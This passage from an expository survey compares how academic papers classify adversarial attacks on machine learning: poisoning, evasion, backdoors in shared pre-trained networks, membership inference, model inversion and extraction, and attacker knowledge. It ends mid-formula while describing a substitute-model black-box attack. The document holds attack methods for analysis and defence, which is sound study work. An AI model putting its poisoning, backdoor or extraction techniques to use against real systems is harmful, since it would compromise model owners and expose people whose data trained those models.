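Their example of indirect poisoning is an attack on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) by finding pieces of data their network traffic had in common. Roberto Perdisci and colleagues could not edit Polygraph's training set, so they had the worm send extra, noisy traffic. This noise shared misleading pieces of data with the worm's real traffic and shifted the threshold at which Polygraph would use a signature. Polygraph then produced signatures that did not match the worm's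 constant features.

Papernot and colleagues describe two experiments from 2016 as examples of indirect attacks at inference. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images with a fast gradient method, printed them, photographed the printouts and gave the photographs to an object-recognition model. The model still misclassified them, and the effect survived blurring and changes in contrast. A different model, in a smartphone app, also misclassified the printouts. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed adversarial patterns on the frames of eyeglasses, which made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer. They added penalties to the search for a pattern so that it would produce one they could print. Getting the model to name any wrong person worked better than getting it to name a particular person.

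Papernot and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples in the physical world need adapted and often larger perturbations. They also suggest that attackers may have fewer errors to exploit when the examples must be physically realisable. That is plausible for a given method of attack, but two successful experiments are weak evidence for it.

The boundary between direct and indirect manipulation is less clear outside computer vision. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues altered malicious apps so that a detector would accept them. Papernot and colleagues discuss this attack under direct manipulation, but their summary table lists it among attacks that work only through the pipeline. Both descriptions make some sense, because the attacker has to change a working program but can do so in ways that change chosen features almost exactly. The same is largely true of a spammer who adds a word to an email.

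Biggio and Roli avoid this problem by using constraints. In their model, the attacker's capability includes the set of changes the application permits. Malicious code has to keep working, for example, and with some detectors an attacker can raise the count of a given instruction but not lower it. When an attacker wants to alter an object in a photograph, the constraints can also rule out changes to the background pixels. This handles printed glasses and malware in the same way. The pipeline is more helpful for finding where the constraints come from, because it directs a tester's attention to the camera and the software behind it.

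### Whom the system's owner trusts

The 2018 version of the SoK contains a trust model that was not in the 2016 preprint. Papernot and colleagues distinguish four classes of actor around a deployed system, and illustrate them with a service that uses face recognition to authenticate people in a company:

- Data owners hold the data or run the environment in which the system operates, like the IT organisation that deploys the service.
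- System providers build the system and its algorithms, like the software vendors.
- Consumers use the service, like the company's staff.
- Outsiders have some access to the system or can influence its inputs without belonging to the other groups.

Each actor may be trusted, untrusted or partially trusted, meaning trusted to do some things but not others. Papernot and colleagues don't recommend a particular assignment of trust and doubt that anyone could list all the good ones.

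In the first version, Papernot and colleagues listed four kinds of access without saying much about how an attacker would obtain them. In the revised version, the trust model explains how an attacker might do so. A malicious user may inject data, and an untrusted component that collects data may allow someone to read or modify it. Logic corruption can even be easy for an attacker who colludes with an untrusted component that trains the model. That makes the strongest attacker seem less far-fetched, because a company that pays a contractor to train its model gives the contractor this access. But Papernot and colleagues never sort the published attacks by actor, so the trust model is more a checklist for designers than a way to classify attacks.

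### The axis in the other surveys

Biggio and Roli keep the old axis and its name, and treat it as part of the attacker's capability. An attack is causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory if the attacker can manipulate only test data. Their summary table has one row for training data and another for test data, with no pipeline or ladder. Their definition of causative is slightly stricter than the Berkeley group's, which required only some control over training. Read literally, it excludes the sender of a dictionary email, who never touches the legitimate messages that the filter later blocks. Biggio and Roli can't have intended this, since they cite that attack among the earliest cases of poisoning.

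Yuan and colleagues summarise the influence axis as whether attacks can poison the training data. They say they will discuss the Berkeley group's three axes for deep learning in their own taxonomy, but it has counterparts for only the other two, because they had already limited the survey to attacks on trained models.

"Adversarial Examples: Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning" adds an axis called attack frequency, which separates one-time attacks from iterative ones. A one-time attack computes the adversarial example in a single step, while an iterative attack updates it repeatedly. Iterative attacks usually produce better examples but need more computation and more queries to the model. A one-time attack may be the only option for an attacker who has to act in real time.

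### What happened to "exploratory"

The Berkeley group had already changed the meaning of "exploratory" from discovering information about the learner to exploiting its mistakes. The earlier meaning, from 2006, also covered some evasion, because Barreno and colleagues included the search for intrusions that the learner fails to recognise. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* used the later meaning, describing exploratory attacks as "exploitation of the classifier".

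Papernot and colleagues cite the 2006 paper for the term "exploratory attack" but use the term in two ways. In their threat model, it means any attack at inference time, whether the attack produces outputs the attacker wants or collects evidence about the model. In their introduction, they say exploratory attacks "induce targeted outputs" and use "oracle attacks" for attacks that extract the model. This narrower sense excludes collecting information about the model, which the 2006 definition emphasised.

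Biggio and Roli say that exploratory attacks are more commonly known as evasion. This conflicts with their summary table, where the row for test data also contains attacks that steal a model or reconstruct private information from it.

Chakraborty and colleagues replace the two-way division with three kinds of attack, which are evasion, poisoning and exploratory. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not alter the training data but uses black-box access to learn as much as possible about the learning algorithm and the patterns in its training data. This definition is close to the original 2006 wording, except that it excludes evasion.

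One of their examples shows how an attacker can learn about a model without making it err. Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models from commercial prediction services that returned a precise confidence value with every answer. A logistic regression model with $d$ features has $d$ weights $w$ and a constant $b$. If it assigns probability $p$ to one of two classes for an input $x$, then

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

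Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. After $d+1$ queries with random inputs, the attacker can normally solve for all the parameters, even if the service classified every input correctly.

Chakraborty and colleagues do not apply their definition consistently. They begin their section on exploratory attacks by saying that such attacks gain information by probing the learner, but in the next sentence the attacker crafts adversarial examples that the learner accepts as legitimate, which is evasion. The first attack in the section also does not meet the black-box condition, because Matt Fredrikson and colleagues assumed white-box access to a model that predicts drug dosages. They knew a patient's dosage and most of the patient's other data, and inferred a missing genetic marker by trying every possible value.

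| Source | What "exploratory" covers | Evasion | Learning about the model or its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Discovering information without altering training | Yes, as a search for undetected intrusions | Yes |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Exploiting misclassifications without affecting training | Yes | Only as a means |
| Papernot and colleagues, introduction | Inducing targeted outputs | Yes | No |
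| Papernot and colleagues, threat model | Any attack at inference | Yes | Yes |
| Biggio and Roli | Manipulating only test data | Yes | Yes, according to their table |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Probing a black-box model for knowledge | No, by definition | Yes |

The three-way division also mixes two criteria, since poisoning differs from evasion in when it happens, while exploratory attacks differ from evasion in what the attacker wants. An attack that steals information during training therefore has no obvious place. Chakraborty and colleagues list one such attack under evasion in their summary table. Briland Hitaj and colleagues had used it to show that a system for training a network collaboratively could leak private data while the network was still learning.

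### Reading the training data

Papernot and colleagues describe reading the training data as the simplest and arguably weakest attack on training. The attacker can use the data to train a surrogate model. This doesn't change the target, so it can't be a causative attack in the Berkeley sense.

Other parts of the same survey fit poorly with this placement. Its table of attacks at inference has a column for whether the attacker has access to training data, which treats such access as a property of an inference attack. Papernot and colleagues say that privacy during training depends on access to the computers that hold the data and model, and they leave this out of scope as a traditional access control problem. Hitaj and colleagues' attack casts doubt on this view because it exploits the learning process itself. Biggio and Roli also leave the cell for privacy attacks on training data empty,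 although the Berkeley group's 2011 extension had allowed for planted examples that make a model reveal something about the rest of its data.

An attacker also doesn't need to read the training data before injecting more. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes the usual attacker as someone who can supply new training data but cannot access the existing database. The sender of a dictionary email, for example, doesn't need to read the victim's inbox. Chakraborty and colleagues otherwise follow the ladder closely, but they state that an attacker who injects data has no access to the training set. They also define training attacks as attempts to influence or corrupt the model, omitting the word "learn" that Papernot and colleagues had included, but still list reading as the weakest such attack.

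It seems better to count reading the training data as part of an attacker's knowledge. Biggio and Roli do this by including the training data among the things an attacker may or may not know. Barreno and colleagues took the same view in 2010, when they gave eavesdropping on network traffic as a way for an attacker to learn about the training set.

### Models that keep learning

The division into phases is clearest when a model learns once and then stays fixed. But many security systems retrain on the data they receive. Barreno and colleagues recognised in 2006 that this could make causative attacks easier, and added that a gradual one might be hard to detect.

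Papernot and colleagues describe these attacks as crafted inputs that the attacker submits at run time, but discuss them under training. Their main example is an anomaly detector much like the sphere around the mean that the Berkeley group analysed in 2006, but this one calculates the mean over a sliding window, so old data eventually drops out. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov gradually shifted the detector by inserting the points that would move the mean farthest, which they could find by linear programming because the detector is simple.

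The phase of an attack depends on how the system uses the input. A message to SpamBayes is an inference input when the filter scores it and becomes a training example if the filter later learns from it, so the same email could evade the filter and later poison it.

Papernot and colleagues classified one attack on reinforcement learning under training and another under inference, although the techniques are similar. In the first, Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir used methods for making adversarial examples to interfere with a program while it was learning, so that it learned the wrong behaviour. In the second, Sandy Huang and colleagues perturbed the surroundings of a program that had already been trained. They could make it act wrongly either at once or after several steps of correct behaviour.

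The old influence axis classifies these cases more simply, because it depends on whether the attacker affects what the system learns, not on when the input arrives. Biggio and Roli therefore count the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, as poisoning. Tay was designed to imitate the people who talked to it, and those users had access to its training data only through conversation. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had begun to make racist remarks.

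### Backdoors in pre-trained networks

Training a large network is expensive, so developers often adapt someone else's trained network to their own task. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a network with a backdoor. The network works normally on most inputs but misclassifies those that contain a trigger known to the attacker. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with an example from *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu and colleagues, in which a backdoored network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

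Biggio and Roli classify backdoors as poisoning attacks on integrity, but they have to broaden the category to do so. Their influence axis covers only the manipulation of data, but they describe a backdoor attacker as manipulating "the training data or the trained model". The attack also spans several stages. The attacker corrupts the network before publishing it, the developer adapts it using data that may be clean, and the attacker later presents the trigger to the finished system. Their requirement that a causative attacker manipulate both training and test data happens to fit this sequence well. But a developer who took "poisoning" to mean bad examples in the training set might check only the data used to adapt the network and find nothing wrong.

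Papernot and colleagues do not discuss backdoors in pre-trained networks. In their ranking of attacker capabilities, an attacker who trains the network could count as modifying the data or as corrupting the learning logic, depending on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. An attacker who edits the parameters of a finished network can produce the same result but fits neither category. Chakraborty and colleagues do not list backdoors in their summary of attacks, and Yuan and colleagues exclude them by assuming that nobody can modify the trained model or its training data.

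The trust model of 2018 is more useful here than any division by stage. Whoever supplies a pre-trained network is a provider, and a developer who uses the network without checking it trusts that provider, perhaps without noticing. Biggio and Roli note that developers commonly reuse networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of images, and warn that poisoning such a shared resource could compromise many of the products built on it.

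## What the attacker wants: integrity, availability and privacy

An attacker who can poison a system's training data can use that access for opposite aims. In 2006 Newsome and colleagues described two such attacks on Polygraph, the program that learned to recognise worms. In the red herring attack, the worm carries extra pieces of data while Polygraph is learning, so Polygraph learns to require those pieces when identifying the worm. The attacker then leaves them out of later copies, which get through. In the correlated outlier attack, the worm carries extra data that also occurs in harmless traffic, which Polygraph then blocks.

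Barreno and colleagues classified the red herring attack as an integrity attack and the correlated outlier attack as an availability attack. In their 2010 article, they gave each category a goal as well as a typical error. An integrity attacker wants to reach whatever the system protects, while an availability attacker wants to interfere with normal operation. For example, a merchant might attack availability by getting an intrusion detector to block customers on their way to a competitor's web store.

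The later surveys separated the attacker's goal from the error the attack causes. Biggio and Roli still classified attacks by goal, Yuan and colleagues by error, and Papernot and colleagues started over with general computer security terms.

### Four properties instead of two

Security engineers traditionally ask whether a system protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Papernot and colleagues apply all three to machine learning. In their definitions, an attack on confidentiality exposes the model's structure or parameters, or the data used to train and test it. An attack on integrity induces outputs or behavior "of the adversary's choosing". The attack is on availability if that behavior keeps legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs or using the system's features.

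Papernot and colleagues add privacy as a fourth property. Huang and colleagues had a single category for anything secret that an attacker learns, but the newer scheme separates confidentiality from privacy by who distrusts whom, though the attacks can be technically identical. The owner of a model that trades on financial markets may not trust its users, and wants the model to stay confidential. Patients whose records go into a medical model may want to keep those records confidential from the model's owner, or to protect their privacy against its other users.

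Papernot and colleagues also pair the four properties by method. Attacks on integrity and availability target the model's outputs, while attacks on confidentiality and privacy extract information. The first two kinds of attack are closely related. An attacker who makes a self-driving car's vision system misread a traffic sign, so that the car accelerates, violates integrity. If the attacker instead feeds it images that make the car stop immediately, the owner can't use the car, so the attack is a denial of service and violates availability.

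This example also helps explain their remark that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation". A classifier returns some answer to every input, and whether a wrong answer amounts to a loss of service depends on the car, the road and the people who rely on them. The remark is less convincing for speed, which Papernot and colleagues list among the things an availability attack can reduce, because anyone can time a model without knowing what its answers are for.

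Although they define four properties, they sort the published attacks by only two, integrity and privacy, and leave out availability. They put attacks on training under two headings, one for integrity and one for privacy and confidentiality, and their table of attacks at inference has columns only for integrity and privacy. Model extraction, their main example of a threat to confidentiality, appears in the privacy column.

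They are also inconsistent about attacks that lower a model's confidence. Under integrity, they discuss an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only when its confidence passes a threshold, so an attacker can evade it by lowering that confidence. But they also count reduced confidence as a loss of quality, which they place under availability.

### Does the system still work?

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's goals differently. An integrity violation evades detection "without compromising normal system operation". An availability violation compromises the functions that legitimate users depend on. A privacy violation obtains private information about the system, its users or its data by reverse-engineering the learning algorithm.

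This is close to the goal that Barreno and colleagues set for availability in 2010, but it no longer mentions false positives or false negatives, so it is easier to apply to a classifier with a thousand classes, none of them malicious. However, "normal operation" is a matter of degree. A spam filter still works if it blocks one legitimate message in a thousand but not if it blocks a third of them, and no obvious point in between marks where an integrity problem becomes an availability problem.

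The immediate effect of an attack can also differ from the attacker's final aim. Huang and colleagues suggested that a spammer might poison a filter until it blocks so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off and then sees the spammer's advertisements. The attack first destroys availability, but its aim is to get spam into the inbox, which was supposed to be what distinguishes an integrity attack. Biggio and Roli's definition would classify it as an availability attack, which seems right for a defender, who has to deal with the blocked mail first.

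### False positives and false negatives

Yuan and colleagues summarise the Berkeley group's axis as "whether an adversarial example belongs to false positive or false negative". They cite both of the group's articles, but neither quite supports this summary.

Availability attacks, as Barreno and colleagues defined them in 2006, involve both false positives and false negatives, so a false negative could be part of an integrity attack or an availability attack. The 2010 wording is closer to the paraphrase, but under it denial of service comes only "usually" from false positives. Barreno and colleagues described two exceptions. They pointed out that some spam filters look for advertisements inside attached images, which takes much longer than reading text. An attacker could send so many images that the filter delays or even blocks legitimate mail, without misclassifying any of the images. They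 also imagined a system that blocks any computer from which an intrusion originates. An attacker could forge intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer, and the system would block that computer even though it had correctly recognised the intrusions.

The paraphrase therefore fits integrity attacks under both definitions, but it defines availability as a type of error, whereas the Berkeley group meant a type of harm.

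Yuan and colleagues turn this axis into one they call adversarial falsification, which separates false positives from false negatives. For a malware detector, a false positive is a harmless program that gets flagged, and a false negative is a harmful one that gets missed. Photographs have no harmful class, so the terms need different meanings. A false positive can be an image that means nothing to a person but that the network assigns to some class with high confidence, while a false negative is an image that a person recognises and the network gets wrong. This usefully separates two kinds of input but has little to do with the attacker's aim, since a misread stop sign is a false negative whether the car speeds up or brakes.

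Yuan and colleagues' restriction to integrity is misleading, because they say the attacks they cover increase both false positives and false negatives. Barreno and colleagues would have counted many of those false positives as attacks on availability, a category that Yuan and colleagues leave out of their classification but still partly cover.

Another difficulty is that "positive" has no fixed meaning. For the Berkeley group, an intrusion was a positive, so an intruder got in through a false negative. In a face-recognition login, recognising an authorised user is a positive, so an impostor gets in through a false positive. Papernot and colleagues rightly use false positives in face recognition as an example of an integrity attack. *Curie* (2016), which proposes a defense for support vector machines, describes Barreno and colleagues' integrity attacks as attempts to raise the false positive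 rate. Its example, in which an authentication system accepts invalid users, fits their idea of integrity, but its definition reverses their wording. Defining the attacker's aim by the harm it causes avoids this confusion.

Chakraborty and colleagues define the attacker's goals entirely by the effect on the classifier's output, from lowering its confidence to forcing a chosen wrong class. They then spend several pages on attacks that steal information without changing the output, which fit none of these goals.

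### Membership inference, inversion and extraction

Three kinds of attack that can reveal confidential information were recent when Papernot and colleagues wrote their survey. In all three, the attacker only has to study a model's answers.

**Membership inference** reveals whether a particular record was part of the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis.

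Reza Shokri and colleagues exploited differences in a model's confidence between examples it was trained on and examples it wasn't. The attacker can't see the target's training data, so the attacker trains several "shadow models" to behave like the target. The attacker knows which records went into these models, and collects the probabilities they return for records inside and outside their training sets. The attacker then uses those probabilities to train another classifier to distinguish records that were in a model's training set from records that weren't. Finally, the attacker queries the target with the record in question and gives the target's output to this classifier.

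The shadow models need data that resembles the target's training data. According to Papernot and colleagues, Shokri and colleagues generated this data by starting from random inputs and repeatedly querying the target to find changes that made it more confident in a given class. This method assumes that inputs the target is confident about are statistically similar to its real training data.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe membership inference as determining whether a record belongs to the same distribution as the training data. That is a different and much less invasive question than whether the record was in the training data. The records of two patients from the same ward may come from the same distribution even if the hospital used only one of them for training.

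A related attack by Ateniese and colleagues looks for a property of the training data as a whole. The attacker trains many models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, then trains a classifier that takes a whole model as its input. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the attack extracted information about speakers' accents from a speech recogniser. Papernot and colleagues note that the attacker must train all these models with the same technique as the target model.

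**Model inversion** works backwards from a model's output to its input. The drug-dosage attack by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues tries every possible value of a missing genetic marker, an approach that quickly becomes impractical as the number of unknowns grows. Twenty unknown features with three possible values each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

Papernot and colleagues doubt that this attack shows a leak in the model. The attacker already knows the patient's stable dose, which correlates strongly with the genetic marker, so the model may have added little to the guess. The objection is serious because a doctor with the same information and a medical textbook might make a similar guess.

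A second attack by Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed a person's face from their name and a face-recognition model's confidence values. The reconstruction is an average of what the model associates with that name, not a copy of a particular training photograph. Papernot and colleagues find the demonstration convincing because each class in the model was a single person. An average image of a broader class, such as "cat", would reveal very little about any one photograph.

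**Model extraction** copies a model. Florian Tramèr and colleagues did this by solving equations built from a prediction service's answers. The attack most obviously harms the owner, who may have spent a lot of money on training. But models can memorise some of their training data, so a stolen copy may also expose the people described in that data. The attack is much harder to scale if the service returns class labels without probabilities.

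Chakraborty and colleagues classify all three as exploratory attacks. This category identifies the attacker's method, which is probing the model, but not who is harmed or what they lose.

Yuan and colleagues leave out the three attacks, as do Akhtar and Mian. Yuan and colleagues name the online prediction services of Amazon, Google and BigML as places where an attacker who sees only a model's outputs might try to fool it. Chakraborty and colleagues report that Shokri and colleagues inferred membership from models trained on Google's and Amazon's services, and that Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from BigML and Amazon. A company that read only about adversarial examples would not learn that the confidence scores it returns can also reveal its model and its customers' data.

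Measuring security by accuracy makes privacy leaks harder to notice. A model can classify every input correctly and still be far more confident about the records it was trained on, and an attacker can use that difference alone to infer whether a record was in the training data.

### The grid and its empty cells

Biggio and Roli combine the attacker's aim with the data the attacker can manipulate:

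| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy or confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion, including adversarial examples | Empty | Model extraction and model inversion |
| Training data | Poisoning to cause specific errors later, including backdoors | Poisoning to cause as many errors as possible | Empty |

Biggio and Roli call this a simplified categorization of the main attacks, so an empty cell does not necessarily mean that they thought such an attack impossible. But the column headings limit what could go in both cells. They describe integrity and availability attacks as "misclassifications", which excludes an attack that only slows the system down. They describe privacy attacks as "querying strategies", which seems to exclude anything done to the training data. Their definitions in the text have neither restriction.

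Examples of availability attacks at test time are hard to find because someone who evades a spam filter, for instance, changes only their own message, and the filter sorts everyone else's mail as before. To disrupt service for others without touching the training data, an attacker has to exhaust a shared resource or trigger a harmful reaction from the system.

The 2006 version of the Berkeley scheme had a gap in nearly the same place. Barreno and colleagues left only one of the eight cells in their table of attacks blank, the one for indiscriminate, exploratory availability attacks. By 2010 they had two hypothetical examples, the overloaded image filter and the forged intrusions. The car that stops for a manipulated image, from the survey by Papernot and colleagues, also belongs here, and it fits even the narrow column heading because it involves a misclassification.

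In 2020 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. The principle is the same as flooding a spam filter with images, except that the attacker designs each input to increase the network's own computation. This extra computation happens inside the model, which counts against the idea that availability makes no sense for a model in isolation.

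Papernot and colleagues also leave the cell for privacy at training time empty, because they treat the secrecy of data during training as an access control problem. That description fits a thief who copies the database, but it overlooks people who are allowed to contribute data.

In 2022 *Truth Serum*, by Tramèr and colleagues, put into practice Huang and colleagues' idea of planting training examples. The poisoned examples made models leak more about other people's training data. Better computer security would not stop this attack, because the attacker never has to read the database. The attacker only needs to add some data and later query the finished model, and an ordinary user of an online service may be able to do both.

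Poisoning meant to cause a later leak does its damage during training, but the attacker collects the information at inference, so the attack could arguably go in either row. Biggio and Roli place backdoors in the training row, although a backdoor also has no effect until the attacker presents the trigger to the finished system. By the same rule, this kind of poisoning belongs in the training row's empty cell.

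### A hard case: poisoning a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, 2012) describes an attack that the surveys classify differently. The attacker looks for the single training example that most reduces the classifier's accuracy.

The attacker first draws a separate validation set of $m$ examples $x_k$ with correct labels $y_k$, each $+1$ or $-1$. If the classifier trained with the poisoned example $x_c$ gives $x_k$ the score $f_{x_c}(x_k)$, the attacker looks for the $x_c$ that maximises

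$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Each term is zero if the classifier is right by a large enough margin, and grows as the score moves towards the wrong side. For an example with label $+1$, a score of $1.5$ adds nothing to the sum and a score of $-0.5$ adds $1.5$.

To find a good $x_c$, the attacker copies a training example from one class and gives it the other class's label. The attacker then updates the classifier, calculates which small change to the example would increase $L$ fastest, makes that change, and repeats until $L$ almost stops growing. The calculation is possible because a support vector machine changes smoothly when a training point moves slightly, as long as the same examples determine its boundary.

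Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one poisoned example was enough to raise the error to 15–20%.

Papernot and colleagues discuss this attack under the heading "Targeting Integrity" because poisoning changes the model's decision boundary, and so targets the integrity of the learning system. They add that an attacker without limits could make the learner adopt any function, which would make the system completely unavailable, so they consider only attackers with limits. On this view, poisoning is an integrity attack unless it makes the system unusable. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise say that poisoning challenges the system's integrity, and *Curie* calls the 2012 attack a causative integrity attack.

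Biggio and Roli classify poisoning that maximises the test error as an availability attack. They describe its aim as denial of service, achieved by causing as many misclassifications as possible in any class. Biggio helped design the 2012 attack, so his account of its purpose has some authority.

| Source | Test | Result for the 2012 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Do errors of both kinds make the system unusable? | Availability, if the damage is great enough |
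| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Does the attacker gain access or deny service? | Unclear, because neither digit is harmful |
| Papernot and colleagues | Does the attacker alter what the model learns? | Integrity |
| Biggio and Roli | Does normal operation survive? | Availability |
| Yuan and colleagues | Does measured performance fall? | Integrity, but outside their scope |

The attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov fits Papernot and colleagues' definition of an availability attack better than their definition of an integrity attack. They define an integrity attack as one that induces outputs of the attacker's choosing, but this attacker doesn't choose any particular output. They define an availability attack as one that tries to make a model unreliable, and say that most such attacks involve poisoned training data or lowered confidence.

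Biggio and Roli's answer is better, though it depends on judging the attack by its objective. The criterion in their column heading is whether the errors compromise normal operation, and an error rate of 15% to 20% isn't enough to determine that. A machine that reads the amounts on cheques would be useless at that rate, but a program that roughly sorts scanned pages for a person to check might still save some work.

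The category affects how a defender looks for an attack. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested testing a newly trained system on known intrusions, variants of them and random points that resemble them, to see whether someone had tampered with its training. An attack that raises the overall error should show up even on ordinary clean test examples, but a backdoor probably won't, because those examples lack the trigger. A developer who files both kinds of attack under integrity might run the clean test, find nothing wrong and conclude that nobody has poisoned the model.

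## What the attacker knows: white-box, grey-box and black-box

The three-axis scheme put Lowd and Meek's two spammers in the same class, although only one of them could test messages against the filter. The later surveys use what the attacker knows as one of the main ways to classify attacks. In the SoK, Papernot and colleagues organise their whole discussion of attacks at inference around it, and Yuan and colleagues make it one of four aspects of their threat model.

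Attacks on deep networks made the question more pressing. One of the simplest, the fast gradient sign method of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, changes an input $x$ with correct label $y$ to

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(w, x, y)\bigr)$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights and $J$ is the cost that training tries to reduce. For an image, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether making a pixel lighter or darker would raise the cost, and the attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. This takes a single step, but it requires the weights. Companies that sell predictions over the internet keep their weights secret, so it mattered a great deal whether an attacker could do without them.

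Roughly, a white-box attacker can see inside the model and a black-box attacker can't. The surveys agree on that much but draw the boundary in different places, and Biggio and Roli add a grey-box category in between. (Yuan and colleagues also call deep learning itself a "black box", but by that they mean that nobody fully understands why it works.)

### Some knowledge or all of it

In the SoK, a white-box attacker "has some information about the model or its original training data". This could be the architecture (the type, number and size of the network's layers), the weights, the training data, or any combination of these. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and relies on information about the model's setting or past inputs. For example, the attacker may treat the model as an oracle, sending it chosen inputs and observing the outputs.

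Yuan and colleagues define a white-box attacker much more narrowly, as one who knows everything about the trained network, including its architecture, weights and training data. Their black-box attacker has no access to the network and, like an ordinary user, sees only the label or confidence score it outputs.

Under the SoK's definitions, a black-box attacker who learns a single fact about the model becomes a white-box attacker. Yuan and colleagues' definitions leave the same attacker unclassified, because one fact is too much knowledge for black-box and far too little for white-box, and there is no category in between.

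An example from the SoK shows the problem with requiring complete knowledge. Companies compress large models to run on smartphones, and someone who reverse-engineers the app may recover the weights. This attacker can use the fast gradient sign method unmodified, because its formula doesn't contain the training data. Papernot and colleagues call this white-box access, which seems right. Yuan and colleagues' definition, read literally, excludes this case because the attacker has never seen the training data. They probably didn't intend this, since they mention gradient calculations when they describe white-box attacks.

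Akhtar and Mian distinguish white-box from black-box attacks by whether the attacker knows the model's weights. Their white-box attacker knows the weights, the architecture, the training method and "in some cases" the training data. Their black-box attacker may know the architecture or the training procedure but "definitely does not know about the model parameters". They note that some researchers call an attack "semi-black-box" if it uses any information about the target, but they choose not to use the term. Their distinction suits gradient attacks, because an attacker needs the weights to calculate the target's gradient. However, it puts a former engineer who remembers the whole design in the same category as an outsider who knows nothing about it.

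### Four components

Biggio and Roli split knowledge into four components and write what an attacker knows as

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the feature set, $f$ the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and $w$ the trained parameters. (Many other papers, including the SoK, use $\theta$ for the parameters themselves.) A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has only a substitute for that component or an estimate of it. Biggio and Roli name four cases:

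| Case | Notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | $\theta_{PK} = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ | The attacker has the training data, the features, the algorithm and the trained parameters. |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (grey-box) | $\theta_{LK\text{-}SD} = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$ | The attacker knows the features and the algorithm, collects similar data, and trains on it to estimate the parameters. |
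| Limited knowledge with surrogate learners (grey-box) | $\theta_{LK\text{-}SL} = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | The attacker knows the features, but has to choose an algorithm as well as collect data. |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | $\theta_{ZK} = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | The attacker has only an approximation of each component. |

Each component can be exact or approximate, which gives sixteen combinations, and the table names four of them. The attacker who took the weights from a phone has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$, where only the training data is approximate. This combination has no name and counts as grey-box, although the attacker can do nearly everything a white-box attacker can.

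It also helps to explain when keeping the weights secret is useful. Chakraborty and colleagues write training as

$$w \leftarrow \mathit{train}(f, X, y, r)$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and their labels, and $r$ is the randomness in the procedure, such as the network's random starting weights. (They write $\theta$ for $w$.) A standard support vector machine has a single best solution, so an attacker with the training data, the algorithm and its settings can retrain it and get the same weights. Hiding them achieves nothing. For a deep network, the attacker would also need $r$, and without it will end up with a different network that behaves similarly.

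The case of surrogate learners covers two different attackers. One doesn't know the algorithm, while the other knows it but finds it too hard to attack directly. A decision tree, for example, has no gradient to follow. The second attacker can make adversarial examples against an easier model and hope that they transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples they had made against a logistic regression model. For this attacker, $\hat{f}$ therefore represents what the attacker uses rather than what the attacker knows.

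The 2014 model listed the classifier's feedback as a fifth component. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli discuss feedback in the text but leave it out of the notation. Lowd and Meek's two spammers differ only in feedback, so they have the same $\theta$ and are again indistinguishable.

Biggio and Roli recommend the perfect-knowledge case for worst-case tests because it gives "empirical upper bounds" on the damage. This is reasonable only if the simulated attacker uses that knowledge well. Some defences flatten the model's gradient until it is close to zero, which leaves a simple white-box attack with no direction to follow. Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around this by using the gradient of a separate model. A fully informed attacker could do the same, so a tester who follows only the target's own gradient would underestimate the damage.

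### The substitute-model attack

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known black-box attack of the period. The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, weights or training data, and can only submit inputs and read the labels returned, without probabilities. The attacker tries to train a substitute network whose class boundaries roughly match the target's.

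In principle, the attacker could submit every possible input, but with $M$ pixels that can each take $K$ values there are $K^M$ of them. Random noise didn't work either, probably because it doesn't resemble real inputs. The procedure they settled on has five steps:

1. Collect a very small set $S_0$ of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
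3. Ask the target to label every image in the current set.
4. Train the substitute on these labels.
5. Make a slightly altered copy of every image, add the copies to the set, and return to step 3.

If $F_k(x)$ is the substitute's score for class $k$ and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label that the target gives to $x$, the fifth step turns the set $S_\rho$ into

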